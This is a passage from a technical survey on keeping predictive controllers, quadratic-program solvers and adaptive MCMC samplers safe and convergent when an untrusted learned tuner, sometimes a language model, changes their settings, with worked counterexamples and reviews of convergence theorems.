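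Real plants never match their models exactly, so robust predictive controllers plan for a set of possible disturbances and keep a margin from each limit. Raising or lowering the margin is risky. In one example, the margin is 1 and the cart's plan brings it exactly that close to the wall. If the tuner raises the margin to 2, the plan becomes invalid, and the cart may be moving too fast for any new plan to keep the larger margin. If the tuner lowers the margin to zero, a plan may run up to the wall, and the next disturbance can push the cart into it.

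One solution is to use two models. A fixed model with fixed margins determines which plans are valid, and the tuner's model only predicts their cost. The first part of the proof then holds no matter how poor the tuner's model is, as long as the fixed margins cover the real disturbances.

Gros and Zanon address the harder case in which learning changes any setting of a robust predictive controller, including its model. Their safety theorem requires every setting to be recursively feasible on its own, with a disturbance set consistent with all data so far. Because settings that are safe one at a time can still fail in sequence, the theorem also requires that the controller adopt a new setting only when the current state has a valid plan under it. To enforce the second condition, software solves the old and new problems side by side and uses the old setting until the new problem has a solution.

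This check suits an untrusted tuner because it doesn't matter where the new setting came from. The system stays safe with at least the probability that the disturbance set covers the plant's behaviour. Because the wait for a valid plan could last forever, Gros and Zanon shrink an update that keeps failing. They prove that, if the disturbance set is correct, the chance of an endless wait becomes negligible for small enough updates. Alternatively, the learning step can include the requirement that the next state has a valid plan under the new setting.

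Gros and Zanon's stability theorem further requires that each update bring the setting closer to a final value by at least a fixed factor, and that the optimal cost change at most in proportion to the change in the setting. A tuner that alternates between $r = 0$ and $r = 150$ never converges, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Software could enforce convergence by allowing ever smaller changes, but the tuner would soon have almost no influence. For updates that don't converge, Gros and Zanon prove a weaker result, input-to-state stability, with the updates treated as a disturbance. They illustrate the theory with two simple simulated examples.

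The robust method, which builds on Zanon and Gros's earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019), is also hard to scale. According to *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022), the prediction model in that scheme must be linear and fixed during learning to keep the computation manageable. This can harm both performance and safety on a strongly nonlinear plant.

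### Learned barriers inside the plan

Some recent controllers add a control barrier function $h$, which is negative at unsafe states, to the plan and learn how cautious it should be. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, require at every predicted step that

$$h(x_{i+1}) \ge (1-\gamma_i)\,h(x_i) - \sigma_i.$$

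The decay rate $\gamma_i$ is the learned setting, and $\sigma_i \ge 0$ is a slack variable that lets the solver violate the condition with a penalty. In one version, the solver chooses rates close to learned reference values. In the other two, a neural network outputs the rates.

Without slack, any rates between 0 and 1 would keep $h$ from becoming negative, even if they changed at every step, and the networks' last layer confines the rates to that range. But the vehicle in the tests has momentum and limited acceleration, so sometimes no command satisfies the condition, and the slack then permits a violation. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues say that recursive feasibility is outside the paper's scope, and that rates from an ordinary network can change sharply between steps. Their third version uses a network with memory to make the rates more consistent. No component can reject a rate, and the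 evidence for safety is empirical, from simulations of a simple vehicle among fixed and moving obstacles.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the model and the barrier from data. Their controller, PECTS, samples many possible plans and discards those that the learned model and barrier predict to be unsafe. They prove a limit on the probability that the system leaves the safe set within $K$ steps:

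$$P \le e^{\,a-(a+b)\ln(1+a/b)} + K\zeta(\delta), \qquad a = \frac{\kappa^K h_0}{\delta}, \quad b = \frac{\sigma^2 S}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $h_0$ is the barrier's starting value. At each step, the barrier's expected next value must be at least $\kappa$ times its current value. The standard deviation of one step is at most $\sigma$, and $S = (1-\kappa^{2K})/(1-\kappa^2)$. $\zeta(\delta)$ bounds the probability that the barrier falls more than $\delta$ below its expected value in one step.

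With $h_0$ close to its maximum of 1, $\kappa = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.02$ and 100 steps, an earlier theorem that uses only the barrier's range of −1 to 1 gives a limit of 68%. The new theorem gives about 9% if the disturbances are Gaussian and $\delta = 0.1$. Both theorems assume that the condition on $\kappa$ holds for the real system, but PECTS enforces it only for the learned model. The theorems also concern a single barrier function, whereas PECTS retrains its barrier periodically. Kaypak and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where it outperformed the alternatives.

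### Language models as tuners

A language model can turn an ordinary request into controller settings. Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025) apply this to mobile robots in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*. In factories, where a bad setting can spoil a product, designers have put a person or a simulation between the language model and the controller.

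In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues, including a co-author from Takeda Pharmaceuticals, developed a system for adjusting a predictive controller in pharmaceutical manufacturing. An operator types a request, and a language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, proposes new controller settings. The operator then types "y" to approve them or "n" to reject them. The researchers tested the system on a bench kit with two heaters and two temperature sensors.

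The language model generally chose sensible settings. When asked to make one temperature respond faster, it cut that temperature's time constant from 30 to 5 seconds, and the temperature then overshot by about 3 °C. When asked to prevent overshoot, it raised both time constants to 60 seconds, which prevented overshoot but slowed the response. It also sent some changes that had no effect.

The most informative test was a safety request to keep one temperature between 38 and 42 °C and its heater between 20% and 70%. The language model set all four limits and the operator approved them, but the temperature still briefly rose above 42 °C. The controller treats heater limits as hard and temperature limits as soft, and the approved settings kept the heater at 20% or more even while the temperature was too high. The operator could refuse any setting, but couldn't tell from a list of plausible numbers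 which limits the controller would enforce. Pershing and colleagues acknowledge that strict temperature limits need another method, and they offer no stability proof for any of the settings or for changes between them.

In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), software makes the decision. Roll-to-roll machines pull a continuous web of material, such as film for flexible electronics, over a series of rollers, and uneven tension wrinkles or damages it. Language-model agents build a simulation, choose a controller and adjust it after trial runs. Every adjustment must pass three tests in simulation before deployment:

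- The motor commands and their rates of change stay within limits.
- Tracking error, settling time and overshoot improve overall.
- The worst error stays below a tolerance when the simulated plant's parameters vary.

The agents compared three controller types and selected a linear quadratic regulator, which applies constant gains calculated from cost weights. Predictive control was only the baseline. Two rounds of adjustment reduced the regulator's tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for the baseline. In a test with a sudden change of speed, three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29, compared with 1.01 for the baseline. Li and colleagues report adjustment rounds only for the regulator, so these figures are weak evidence about which type of controller is better.

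The "real" machine in these tests was a second simulation with different parameters, and hardware trials have not yet been done. The adjustments helped even though the filter's model was deliberately wrong (for instance, it used a friction coefficient of 10 instead of 15). This is encouraging, but passing a finite number of simulated runs does not certify that a setting is stable. The filter also tests each new setting only as a constant, which suits a few adjustments between trial runs but not continual changes.

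One language-model design comes with a Lyapunov argument, although the controller is not predictive. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator*, gave a language model the responses of a poorly understood system and of a well-behaved reference system. The language model designed a correction to the existing controller that makes the poorly understood system behave like the reference, and a user could ask for revisions after each trial. On a soft robot arm and a humanoid robot, the method outperformed several conventional adaptive controllers.

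Zhou and colleagues' analysis does not prove their conclusion that the error goes to zero within a certain region. They use the Lyapunov function $\tfrac12(e_1^2 + e_2^2)$, where $e_1$ is the position error and $e_2$ the velocity error. When $e_2$ is positive, their inequality guarantees a decrease in this function only if $1.02e_1 + e_2$ exceeds about 15, so it cannot prove that small errors disappear. The calculation also assumes that the system responds to commands with a constant strength of 1, but in the example they analyse the strength varies between 0 and 4, and at 0 corrections have no effect.

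## Quadratic-program solvers with a learned step parameter

At every step, a predictive controller has to solve an optimisation problem. If the model is linear and the cost quadratic, this is a quadratic program:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac12 x^{\mathsf T}Px + q^{\mathsf T}x \quad \text{subject to}\quad l \le Ax \le u.$$

The vector $x$ contains the unknowns, such as the planned commands. The matrix $P$ and the vector $q$ define the cost, and each row of $A$ defines a constraint with a lower and an upper limit. The programs in this section are convex, meaning the cost never curves downwards, so a solver cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum.

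Changing the solver's settings doesn't alter the problem or its correct answer, whereas changing the controller's weights alters both. If a tuner can change only the solver's settings, a sound check on the result therefore limits the harm to a delay, although the solver may never finish.

### Three updates and two settings

OSQP (Operator Splitting Quadratic Program) is a widely used solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps a separate copy $z$ of the constraint values $Ax$ and gradually forces the two to agree. A vector of multipliers $y$, one per constraint, acts as a price on the disagreement. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *A Learning-Based Inexact ADMM for Solving Quadratic Programs*, write each iteration as three updates. With relaxation included, and without a small term that keeps $x$ near its previous value, they are

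$$x \leftarrow \arg\min_x\ \tfrac12 x^{\mathsf T}Px + q^{\mathsf T}x + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\left|Ax - z + y/\rho\right|^2,$$

$$z^{+} = \Pi(h + y/\rho), \qquad h = \alpha Ax + (1-\alpha)z,$$

$$y^{+} = y + \rho\,(h - z^{+}).$$

Here $\Pi$ moves any value outside its limits to the nearest limit. The penalty $\rho$ determines how strongly the solver penalizes differences between $Ax$ and $z$. The relaxation $\alpha$ scales the step, and values above 1 make the solver overshoot. OSQP sets $\alpha$ to 1.6 by default.

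Changing $\rho$ takes a lot of computation because the $x$ update solves a linear system whose matrix contains $\rho$. The solver saves time by factorising that matrix once and reusing the result, so it must factorise the matrix again when $\rho$ changes. It can change $\alpha$ without refactorising.

A problem with one unknown shows how the settings affect speed. The solver has to minimise $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x = 1$. The answer is $x = 1$ with multiplier $y = 2$. Starting from $z = 1$ and $y = 0$, with $\rho = \alpha = 1$, successive values of $x$ are 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so the error halves each time. In general, each iteration multiplies the error by

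$$1 - \frac{\alpha\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This factor has absolute value less than 1 for every positive $\rho$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. When $\alpha = 2.2$ and $\rho = 10$, it equals −1 and the solver oscillates forever.

The same range works for every convex quadratic program that has a solution. If $\rho$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed throughout the run, any $\rho > 0$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 2 guarantee that the difference between $Ax$ and $z$ converges to zero and the objective value approaches its minimum.

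### A penalty that keeps changing

An even simpler problem shows that the guarantee doesn't cover a changing penalty. There is one unknown and no cost, and $x$ must lie between minus and plus one million and also equal zero. Let $z$ be the copy that belongs to the wide limits, and $y$ the multiplier for $x = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same penalty for both constraints, the updates reduce to

$$x = \tfrac12\left(z - y/\rho\right), \qquad z^{+} = x, \qquad y^{+} = y + \rho x,$$

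as long as $z$ stays inside the wide limits. The correct answer is zero for both $z$ and $y$. The table shows $(z, y)$ for two constant penalties and for a tuner that alternates between them:

| Iteration | $\rho = 1$ held | $\rho = 10$ held | 1 and 10 in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 5) | (0.23, 2.75) |
| 3 | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.25, 2.5) | (−1.26, 1.49) |
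| 4 | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.71, −5.57) |
| 5 | (−0.13, −0.13) | (−0.13, −1.25) | (2.43, −3.14) |
| 6 | (0, −0.13) | (0, −1.25) | (1.37, 10.59) |

The alternating run soon grows about 1.9-fold every two iterations. With either penalty held constant, each iteration halves the quantity

$$\rho z^2 + y^2/\rho,$$

which is a Lyapunov function for that penalty. But its definition contains $\rho$. The second iteration halves the function for $\rho = 10$, from 2.53 to 1.26, while the function for $\rho = 1$ rises from 0.5 to 7.6.

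Alternating between the two penalties causes growth here once they differ by a factor of about 7. OSQP normally makes the penalty for equality constraints 1,000 times that for inequalities, and with that rule growth occurs only if the alternating penalties differ by a factor of more than about 1,000.

Researchers have long known that changing the penalty can void the convergence proof. In *Adaptive ADMM with Spectral Penalty Parameter Selection*, Xu, Figueiredo and Goldstein (2017) note that ADMM is stable with any constant penalty but is not guaranteed to converge with an adaptive one unless the penalty is fixed after finitely many iterations. They also cite a weaker condition from 2000, which requires either the relative increases or the relative decreases of the penalty to have a finite sum.

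### RLQP

In *Accelerating Quadratic Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Ichnowski, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to set OSQP's penalty and called the result RLQP. In one version, the network receives two numbers that measure the overall remaining error and sets a single penalty, from which OSQP's usual rule derives the rest. In the other, it sets each constraint's penalty separately, using the constraint's distance from its nearest limit, the difference between its entries in $Ax$ and $z$, its multiplier, its current penalty and the same two overall error measures.

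During training, the network lost one point for every block of iterations until the problem was solved. Ichnowski and colleagues consider penalties from $10^{-6}$ to $10^6$ reasonable, and the harmful alternations above fall well within that range.

RLQP was up to three times as fast as OSQP on seven families of randomly generated problems, and the version with separate penalties was 1.3 times as fast on a standard set of linear programs. However, a network trained on problems with 10 to 50 unknowns became slower than OSQP's own rule once the problems were large enough. A general network was also slower than that rule on problems from robot motion planning, but training on the robot problems made RLQP about 1.4 times as fast as OSQP.

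Ichnowski and colleagues warn that "bad actions can cause the solver to fail to converge", so they limited the number of training steps. In their test on 12 problems from the public library QPLIB, OSQP solved ten within the limits on time and iterations, the learned version with separate penalties solved nine, and the learned version with a single penalty solved five. Both learned versions ran out of time or iterations on one problem that OSQP solved in 0.1 seconds. On another, OSQP failed, while the version with separate penalties took one second. Ichnowski and colleagues suspect that the failures came from problems unlike those in training. The cause could be a poor choice of penalty, harmful changes between penalties, or both, but the results do not show which.

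### Changes with a finite sum

Lin, Goulart and Furieri (2026), in *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees*, prove that the solver still converges when its penalty and relaxation settings change during a solve and differ between constraints, provided the changes shrink fast enough. Every penalty must stay between two positive bounds, and every relaxation between a positive lower bound and an upper bound below 2. The size of a change is the larger of the old and new values divided by the smaller, minus 1. If the largest penalty change and the largest relaxation change at each iteration both have finite sums over the whole run, the solver's errors go to zero and the objective approaches its minimum.

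When the settings are constant, the sum is zero, so the theorem includes the fixed-setting guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the problem is convex and has a solution with multipliers. Adaptive random samplers rely on a similar idea called diminishing adaptation.

Lin and colleagues let a neural network choose $\alpha$ between 1.25 and 1.95 every ten iterations. The largest possible jump has size

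$$\frac{1.95}{1.25} - 1 = 0.56.$$

If a tuner makes this jump every ten iterations forever, the sum is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Lin and colleagues therefore freeze $\alpha$ after 500 iterations, which limits the tuner to at most 50 jumps and the sum to at most 28. Shrinking each proposed change by an exponentially decaying factor would also work.

The proof follows the distance between the solver's internal state and a solution. Let $D$ be the square of this distance, with each constraint's contribution divided by its own $\rho\alpha$. While the settings stay the same, an iteration lowers $D$ by at least $2/\alpha_{\max} - 1$ times the squared length of the step, measured with the same weights. For $\alpha_{\max} = 1.95$ this number is about 0.026. Changing the settings changes the weights, and a new $\rho$ also moves the point that represents the solution. Together these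 effects multiply $D$ by at most $1 + \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks in proportion to the change for small changes. This gives

$$D_{k+1} \le (1+\varepsilon_k)\,D_k - 0.026\,|\text{step}_k|^2.$$

If the $\varepsilon_k$ have a finite sum, the product of the factors $1 + \varepsilon_k$ is finite, so $D$ stays bounded. Since $D$ cannot be negative, the squared steps also have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero. Lin and colleagues then show that vanishing steps imply vanishing errors. The argument does not show that $D$ falls by a fixed percentage, so it gives no bound on the number of iterations.

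### One relaxation or one per constraint

The same inequality gives a stronger result when $\rho$ is fixed and all constraints share one $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ then scales all the weights in $D$ by the same factor. Multiplying the inequality by the current $\alpha$ removes that factor and leaves a single measure of distance that never increases at any setting. This measure serves as a shared Lyapunov function, so the finite-sum condition is unnecessary. Clipping $\alpha$ to a range such as 1.25 to 1.95 is enough for eventual convergence, even if an untrusted tuner changes it at every iteration.

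Separate relaxations do not have this protection. Take the problem with the wide limits again, but write the other constraint as $0.1x = 0$ and fix $\rho$ at 1. With relaxations $\alpha_1$ for the wide limits and $\alpha_2$ for the equality, the updates are

$$x = \frac{z - 0.1y}{1.01}, \qquad z^{+} = \alpha_1 x + (1-\alpha_1)z, \qquad y^{+} = y + 0.1\,\alpha_2 x.$$

Suppose the tuner uses $\alpha_1 = 1.95$ and $\alpha_2 = 1.25$ for ten iterations, swaps the two values for the next ten, and repeats. The error then grows by about 45% every 20 iterations, although it would eventually shrink by about 7% every 20 iterations if the tuner kept either pair fixed. Both values are within the range that Lin and colleagues use, and the tuner acts no more often than theirs does.

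Freezing the settings after 500 iterations restores convergence, as the theorem guarantees. But when the solver starts from $z = 0$ and $y = 1$, the error has grown roughly 10,000-fold by then, and the solver needs about 2,400 more iterations to return to its starting error.

### What learning the relaxation gains

Lin and colleagues trained their networks on small problems with known solutions and tested them on 100 larger ones from each of five families. They also tested 100 problems from one predictive controller, which differed only in the starting state. The table gives the average running time in seconds. The last column shows the fastest of four learned versions, chosen after the fact:

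| Problems | Fixed $\rho$, standard | Fixed $\rho$, one learned $\alpha$ | OSQP's rule for $\rho$, standard | OSQP's rule for $\rho$, best learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.803 | 0.653 | 0.808 | 0.662 |
| Portfolio choice | 1.981 | 1.721 | 1.645 | 1.468 |
| Lasso regression | 1.972 | 1.667 | 3.644 | 1.772 |
| Support vector machine | 6.715 | 6.000 | 7.959 | 7.059 |
| Control | 7.350 | 6.043 | 1.518 | 1.551 |
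| Predictive controller | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.169 | 0.168 |

With $\rho$ fixed, learning a single $\alpha$ reduced solve time by 11% to 19%. Learning a separate $\alpha$ for each constraint needed about as many iterations but took longer, because the network had to run for every constraint. Of the two, only the single $\alpha$ is safe under arbitrary changes.

The gains from learning $\alpha$ are small next to those from a good $\rho$. On the two sets of control problems, OSQP's ordinary rule for $\rho$ cut the time by more than three quarters, and learning $\alpha$ as well made almost no difference. On the regression problems, the same rule nearly doubled the time because of the extra factorisations. The best learned version halved that time, but a fixed $\rho$ with one learned $\alpha$ was faster still.

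The solver reached the required accuracy on every problem. Many solves ended before the freeze could matter. With $\rho$ fixed and one learned $\alpha$, solves averaged fewer than 500 iterations in three of the five families. Lin and colleagues also saw stable convergence without any freeze, and they note that their theorem does not cover those runs. For one $\alpha$ and a fixed $\rho$, the stronger argument above explains this convergence. For separate relaxations, the swapping example shows that a worse tuner could have prevented it. In the runs where OSQP also adapts $\rho$, the theorem also requires the changes in $\rho$ to have a finite sum, so freezing $\alpha$ alone doesn't satisfy it.

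### A correct answer, an eventual answer and an answer in time

A solver can guarantee that any answer it returns is correct, that it will eventually return one, or that it will return one by a deadline. An untrusted model that sets the step parameter affects each guarantee differently.

Correctness depends on a residual test, which measures how far a proposed answer is from satisfying the conditions for a minimum. For OSQP, the test uses

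$$r_{\text{primal}} = Ax - z, \qquad r_{\text{dual}} = Px + q + A^{\mathsf T}y.$$

When both residuals are zero, $x$ is optimal, because the updates of $z$ and $y$ satisfy the remaining condition at every iteration, as Gao and colleagues explain. The residual formulas contain neither $\rho$ nor $\alpha$, so a poor setting of these parameters cannot make a bad answer pass. This holds only if trusted software calculates the residuals from the original problem and sets the tolerances, which the tuner must not control.

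An answer that passes the test has small residuals but may not be close to the exact answer. With a tolerance of 0.001, the test for the constraint $0.1x = 0$ accepts any $x$ up to 0.01 in size. The tuner can therefore influence which of the acceptable answers the solver returns. An engineer who needs a tighter limit on $x$ has to tighten the tolerance or rescale the constraint.

An untrusted tuner can prevent eventual convergence by endlessly changing $\rho$ or the separate relaxations. Freezing the settings stops it.

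A deadline is harder to guarantee because a tuner can make the solver miss it even by keeping the setting constant. For example, when the solver minimises $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x = 1$, the fixed-setting guarantee covers a penalty of $10^{-6}$ with $\alpha = 1$, but the solver needs about 690,000 iterations to halve the error.

In a real-time controller, a late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. A controller that issues 100 commands per second has 10 milliseconds for each. If the solver has not finished by then, the controller has only an intermediate result, which may violate the plant's limits. It can keep following its previous plan, but only briefly, because prediction errors accumulate.

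With a second processor core, one copy of the solver can use the tuner's settings while another uses trusted settings, and the controller takes the first answer that passes the residual test. The tuner can then never make the answer later than it would have been without a tuner. Guaranteeing the deadline still requires a proof that the trusted copy finishes in time.

### Certifying a whole schedule in advance

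In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) calculate such a guarantee for learned settings. They learn a relaxation $\alpha_k$ and a momentum $\beta_k$ for each of a fixed number $K$ of iterations. Momentum carries part of the previous step into the next one. The penalty is also learned but stays constant during a solve, so no new factorisations are needed and every iteration uses the same underlying map $S$. In a suitable norm, this map never increases the distance between two points.

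After training, a method called performance estimation finds the worst result the schedule could produce. It searches over every possible map with that property, and every run of the schedule on such a map, for the largest error left after $K$ iterations. Only the inner products between the iterates matter, so the search becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix without negative eigenvalues. Its size grows with $K$ but not with the number of unknowns in the original problem. The result is a number $\gamma$ for which

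$$|s_K - S(s_K)|^2 \le \gamma\,|s_0 - s^\star|^2,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s^\star$ a solution. The left side is zero only at a solution. To turn the bound into a definite accuracy at a deadline, an engineer also needs to know how far from the solution the solver may start.

Sambharya and colleagues trained schedules for a simulated quadcopter's OSQP-based predictive controller on ten problems and tested them on 1,000. Ordinary OSQP with constant settings took 1,113 iterations on average to bring the residuals down to 0.01, with $\gamma = 0.071$. The certified schedule, trained with a penalty on large $\gamma$, took 18 iterations, with $\gamma = 0.099$. A schedule trained for speed alone took 16, with $\gamma = 2.15$. The certified schedule was therefore about 60 times as fast as ordinary OSQP on typical problems, with a slightly weaker worst-case guarantee. Leaving out the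 penalty saved two iterations but made the guarantee about 21 times weaker.

In a signal-reconstruction test with a different solver, the uncertified schedules diverged when the signals had three times the variance of those in training. They ended at least 100 million times further from the optimal objective value than they had started. The certified schedule still did better than a standard accelerated method.

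This approach suits an untrusted model that proposes a schedule ahead of time. Trusted software can compute $\gamma$ and reject the schedule if $\gamma$ is too large. The certificate covers only that schedule, so changing it in response to progress during a solve requires a new calculation.

### Limiting what the learned part can do

*Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* takes the opposite approach and lets a model react freely within a shrinking limit. In it, Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025) start from a solver that multiplies its distance from the solution by at most a known factor $\gamma < 1$ at every iteration. A learned model then adds a correction $v_t$ to each step. If $d_t$ is the distance after $t$ iterations,

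$$d_{t+1} \le \gamma d_t + |v_t|.$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting distance is 1, and trusted software caps the correction at $0.9^t$. Repeating the inequality gives

$$d_t \le 0.9^t\left(1 + \frac{t}{0.9}\right).$$

Without corrections, 100 iterations are guaranteed to bring the distance below 0.000027. With the worst possible corrections, 149 iterations are enough. The untrusted model can therefore add at most 49 iterations, which the engineer can include in the deadline.

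Like the Youla controllers, this structure adds a free part to a trusted base. It is similarly complete, since Martin and colleagues prove that every algorithm with the same rate of convergence, apart from some that keep jumping between solutions, can be written as the base solver plus a correction that decays at this rate. The theorem requires a base solver that gets closer to the solution at every iteration, as gradient descent does on suitable problems. For faster methods that sometimes move away from the solution first, Martin and colleagues allow corrections only at intervals. Their examples use gradient-type solvers rather than ADMM.

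In one experiment without the decaying limit, a network trained for 30 iterations sometimes diverged when run for longer, even on problems from the training distribution. In another experiment, the version with the limit improved a predictive controller that had time for only a few solver iterations per command.

Gao and colleagues check each step instead of capping it. Their network replaces the $x$ update, the part of an iteration that takes the most computation. The solver accepts the network's guess only if it lowers the function being minimised and leaves a sufficiently small gradient. Otherwise, a conventional method does the update. Convergence therefore does not depend on the quality of the network. On their test problems, the method was up to 14 times as fast as OSQP. The check does not guarantee a deadline, because a network whose guesses always failed would make every iteration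 slower.

In interior-point solvers, the difference between eventual and timely answers can be large. These solvers replace each inequality with a barrier, a term added to the objective that rises steeply near the limit, and reduce the barrier's weight over successive rounds. Bertoncini, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Interior Point Methods in Convex Quadratic Programming*, let a network choose how fast to reduce it. The network also controls the accuracy of each round and three regularisation weights, which keep the calculations numerically stable. The convergence proof requires the barrier weight to go to zero, the sum of the permitted errors across rounds to be finite, and the regularisation weights to stay positive and bounded.

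The interface enforces these conditions by allowing the network only to multiply each setting by a factor between 0.05 and 0.95. The barrier weight therefore shrinks by at least 5% per round, and the permitted errors add up to at most 20 times the initial one. Apart from tiny lower limits that protect against rounding errors, every sequence of choices satisfies the proof's conditions.

On 100 problems from the Maros–Mészáros collection, a standard set of difficult quadratic programs, the learned version was faster than the original solver on about 74%. It solved one problem in 0.02 seconds instead of 6.4. But it solved only about 92% within the 50-round limit, whereas the original solved all of them. A hostile tuner could do far worse within the permitted range. If it always chose 0.95, the barrier weight would still be 7.7% of its initial value after 50 rounds, which is usually far too large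 for the required accuracy of $10^{-6}$.

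## Random samplers that adapt as they run

A random sampler produces a long list of random values, and only their overall proportions can be right or wrong. Software therefore can't check each value the way it can check a solver's answer against the equations it should satisfy. If a tuner changes the sampler's settings in response to the values it produces, the proportions can be badly wrong even though every setting is proved correct.

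### Sampling by random walk

Statisticians can often calculate how probable one possibility is relative to another but cannot sum over all of them. In an epidemic model with 20 parameters, for example, they may find that one combination of values is three times as probable as another, but there are far too many combinations to add up. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the sum with a random walk that, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability under the distribution of interest, called the target. An average along the walk then approximates the average over the target.

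Green, Łatuszyński and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian computation*, describe the standard method, Metropolis–Hastings. From the current state $x$, the sampler draws a candidate $y$ from a proposal distribution $q(y|x)$. It moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(y)\,q(x|y)}{\pi(x)\,q(y|x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. Here $\pi$ is the target, and only its ratio between two states matters. Suppose state A is twice as probable as state B, and the sampler proposes moves between them equally often in each direction. It then accepts every move from B to A and half of the moves from A to B. Once the walk is at A twice as often as at B, the traffic in the two directions is equal and the proportions stay as they are.

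This argument works for any proposal that stays fixed. If the walk can also reach every region and does not move in a fixed cycle, its distribution converges to the target. The sampler therefore has a fixed-setting guarantee, where the setting is usually the proposal's width and shape.

The proposal width determines how fast the walk converges. Narrow proposals give tiny steps, and the sampler rejects most wide ones. A widely used rule is to choose the width so that the sampler accepts about 23% of proposals. The right width depends on the target and isn't known in advance, so adaptive samplers estimate it from the values they have already drawn.

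### Two correct settings and a wrong answer

Liang (2026), in *Lecture Notes for STAT546*, gives a very small example of how this can fail. The target gives two states a probability of one half each. At every step the sampler switches state with probability $\theta$, so its transition kernel, the table of probabilities for the next state, is

$$P_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\theta & \theta \\ \theta & 1-\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

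Every $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1 preserves the target, because the walk switches equally often in both directions when it divides its time equally. Now let a tuner use $\theta = 0.1$ in the first state and $\theta = 0.9$ in the second. The walk rarely leaves the first state and almost always leaves the second. If $p$ is its share of time in the first state, the traffic balances when

$$0.1\,p = 0.9\,(1-p),$$

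which gives $p = 0.9$. The sampler reports 90% for a state whose true probability is 50%. At every step it used a correct kernel and moved with exactly the probability that the kernel prescribes. The error comes from the link between the setting and the state.

If the tuner instead follows a list of settings written in advance, the probability $p_n$ of being in the first state at step $n$ obeys

$$p_{n+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\theta_n)\left(p_n - \tfrac12\right).$$

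For any sequence of settings $\theta_n$ fixed in advance, each between 0.1 and 0.9, every step reduces the gap to at most 80% of its previous size, so the sampler converges. It can still fail, though, if a tuner chooses the settings after seeing the state. If the sampler were deterministic, a guarantee for every fixed sequence would cover that tuner too, but here the tuner's choices depend on how the random moves turn out.

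One remedy is to deny the tuner access to the sampler's current state. Roberts and Rosenthal (2005), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, prove that settings chosen independently of the current state always preserve the target distribution. They suggest running a second sampler alongside the main one and tuning only from the second. But a sampler that preserves the target distribution may still fail to converge to it. In one of their examples, which has four states, alternating between two correct kernels can make the sampler move back and forth between two states forever.

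### A reasonable rule that gets stuck

Roberts and Rosenthal show that a sensible tuning rule can fail in the same way as the contrived-looking one in Liang's example. Their sampler moves along a row of four states, to which the target could give probabilities of 0.01, 0.000001, 0.495 and 0.495. The sampler proposes a random position within its current reach, which is one or two places, and rejects candidates beyond the ends of the row. The tuner sets the reach to two after an accepted move, since there may be room for larger steps, and to one after a rejection.

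If the reach is fixed at either one or two, the walk eventually visits the states in the right proportions. When the rule adjusts the reach, the walk spends about 95% of its time in the first state, which should get 1%. It usually enters that state by a jump of two from the third. If the sampler rejects the next candidate, the reach drops to one, and the walk can leave only through the second state, which is 10,000 times less probable than the first. A reach of two would let the walk jump straight back to the third state, but the tuner widens the reach only after an accepted move, and the sampler rejects almost every move to the second state. Leaving then takes 20,000 steps on average.

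### Diminishing adaptation and containment

Roberts and Rosenthal give two conditions that together guarantee convergence. Let $X_n$ be the state and $\Gamma_n$ the setting at step $n$, and let $P_\gamma(x,\cdot)$ be the distribution of the next state from $x$ under setting $\gamma$. The distance $\|\cdot\|$ between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event.

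Diminishing adaptation requires the effect of each change of setting to fade:

$$D_n = \sup_x \left\|P_{\Gamma_{n+1}}(x,\cdot) - P_{\Gamma_n}(x,\cdot)\right\| \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

For any given size, the chance that the tuner makes a larger change must go to zero as the sampler runs. The tuner can achieve this by making ever smaller changes or by making changes less and less often.

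Containment concerns the time that the sampler would need if the setting stayed fixed from now on:

$$M_\varepsilon(x,\gamma) = \min\left\{n \ge 1 : \left\|P_\gamma^n(x,\cdot) - \pi\right\| \le \varepsilon\right\}.$$

For every $\varepsilon$, the number of steps needed, $M_\varepsilon(X_n,\Gamma_n)$, must be bounded in probability. That is, for any $\delta > 0$ there is a single $N$ such that, at every step $n$ of the run, this number exceeds $N$ with probability at most $\delta$.

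Neither tuner described so far satisfies diminishing adaptation. Liang's tuner changes $\theta$ by 0.8 whenever the walk switches state, and the other keeps changing the reach at a rate that does not decrease.

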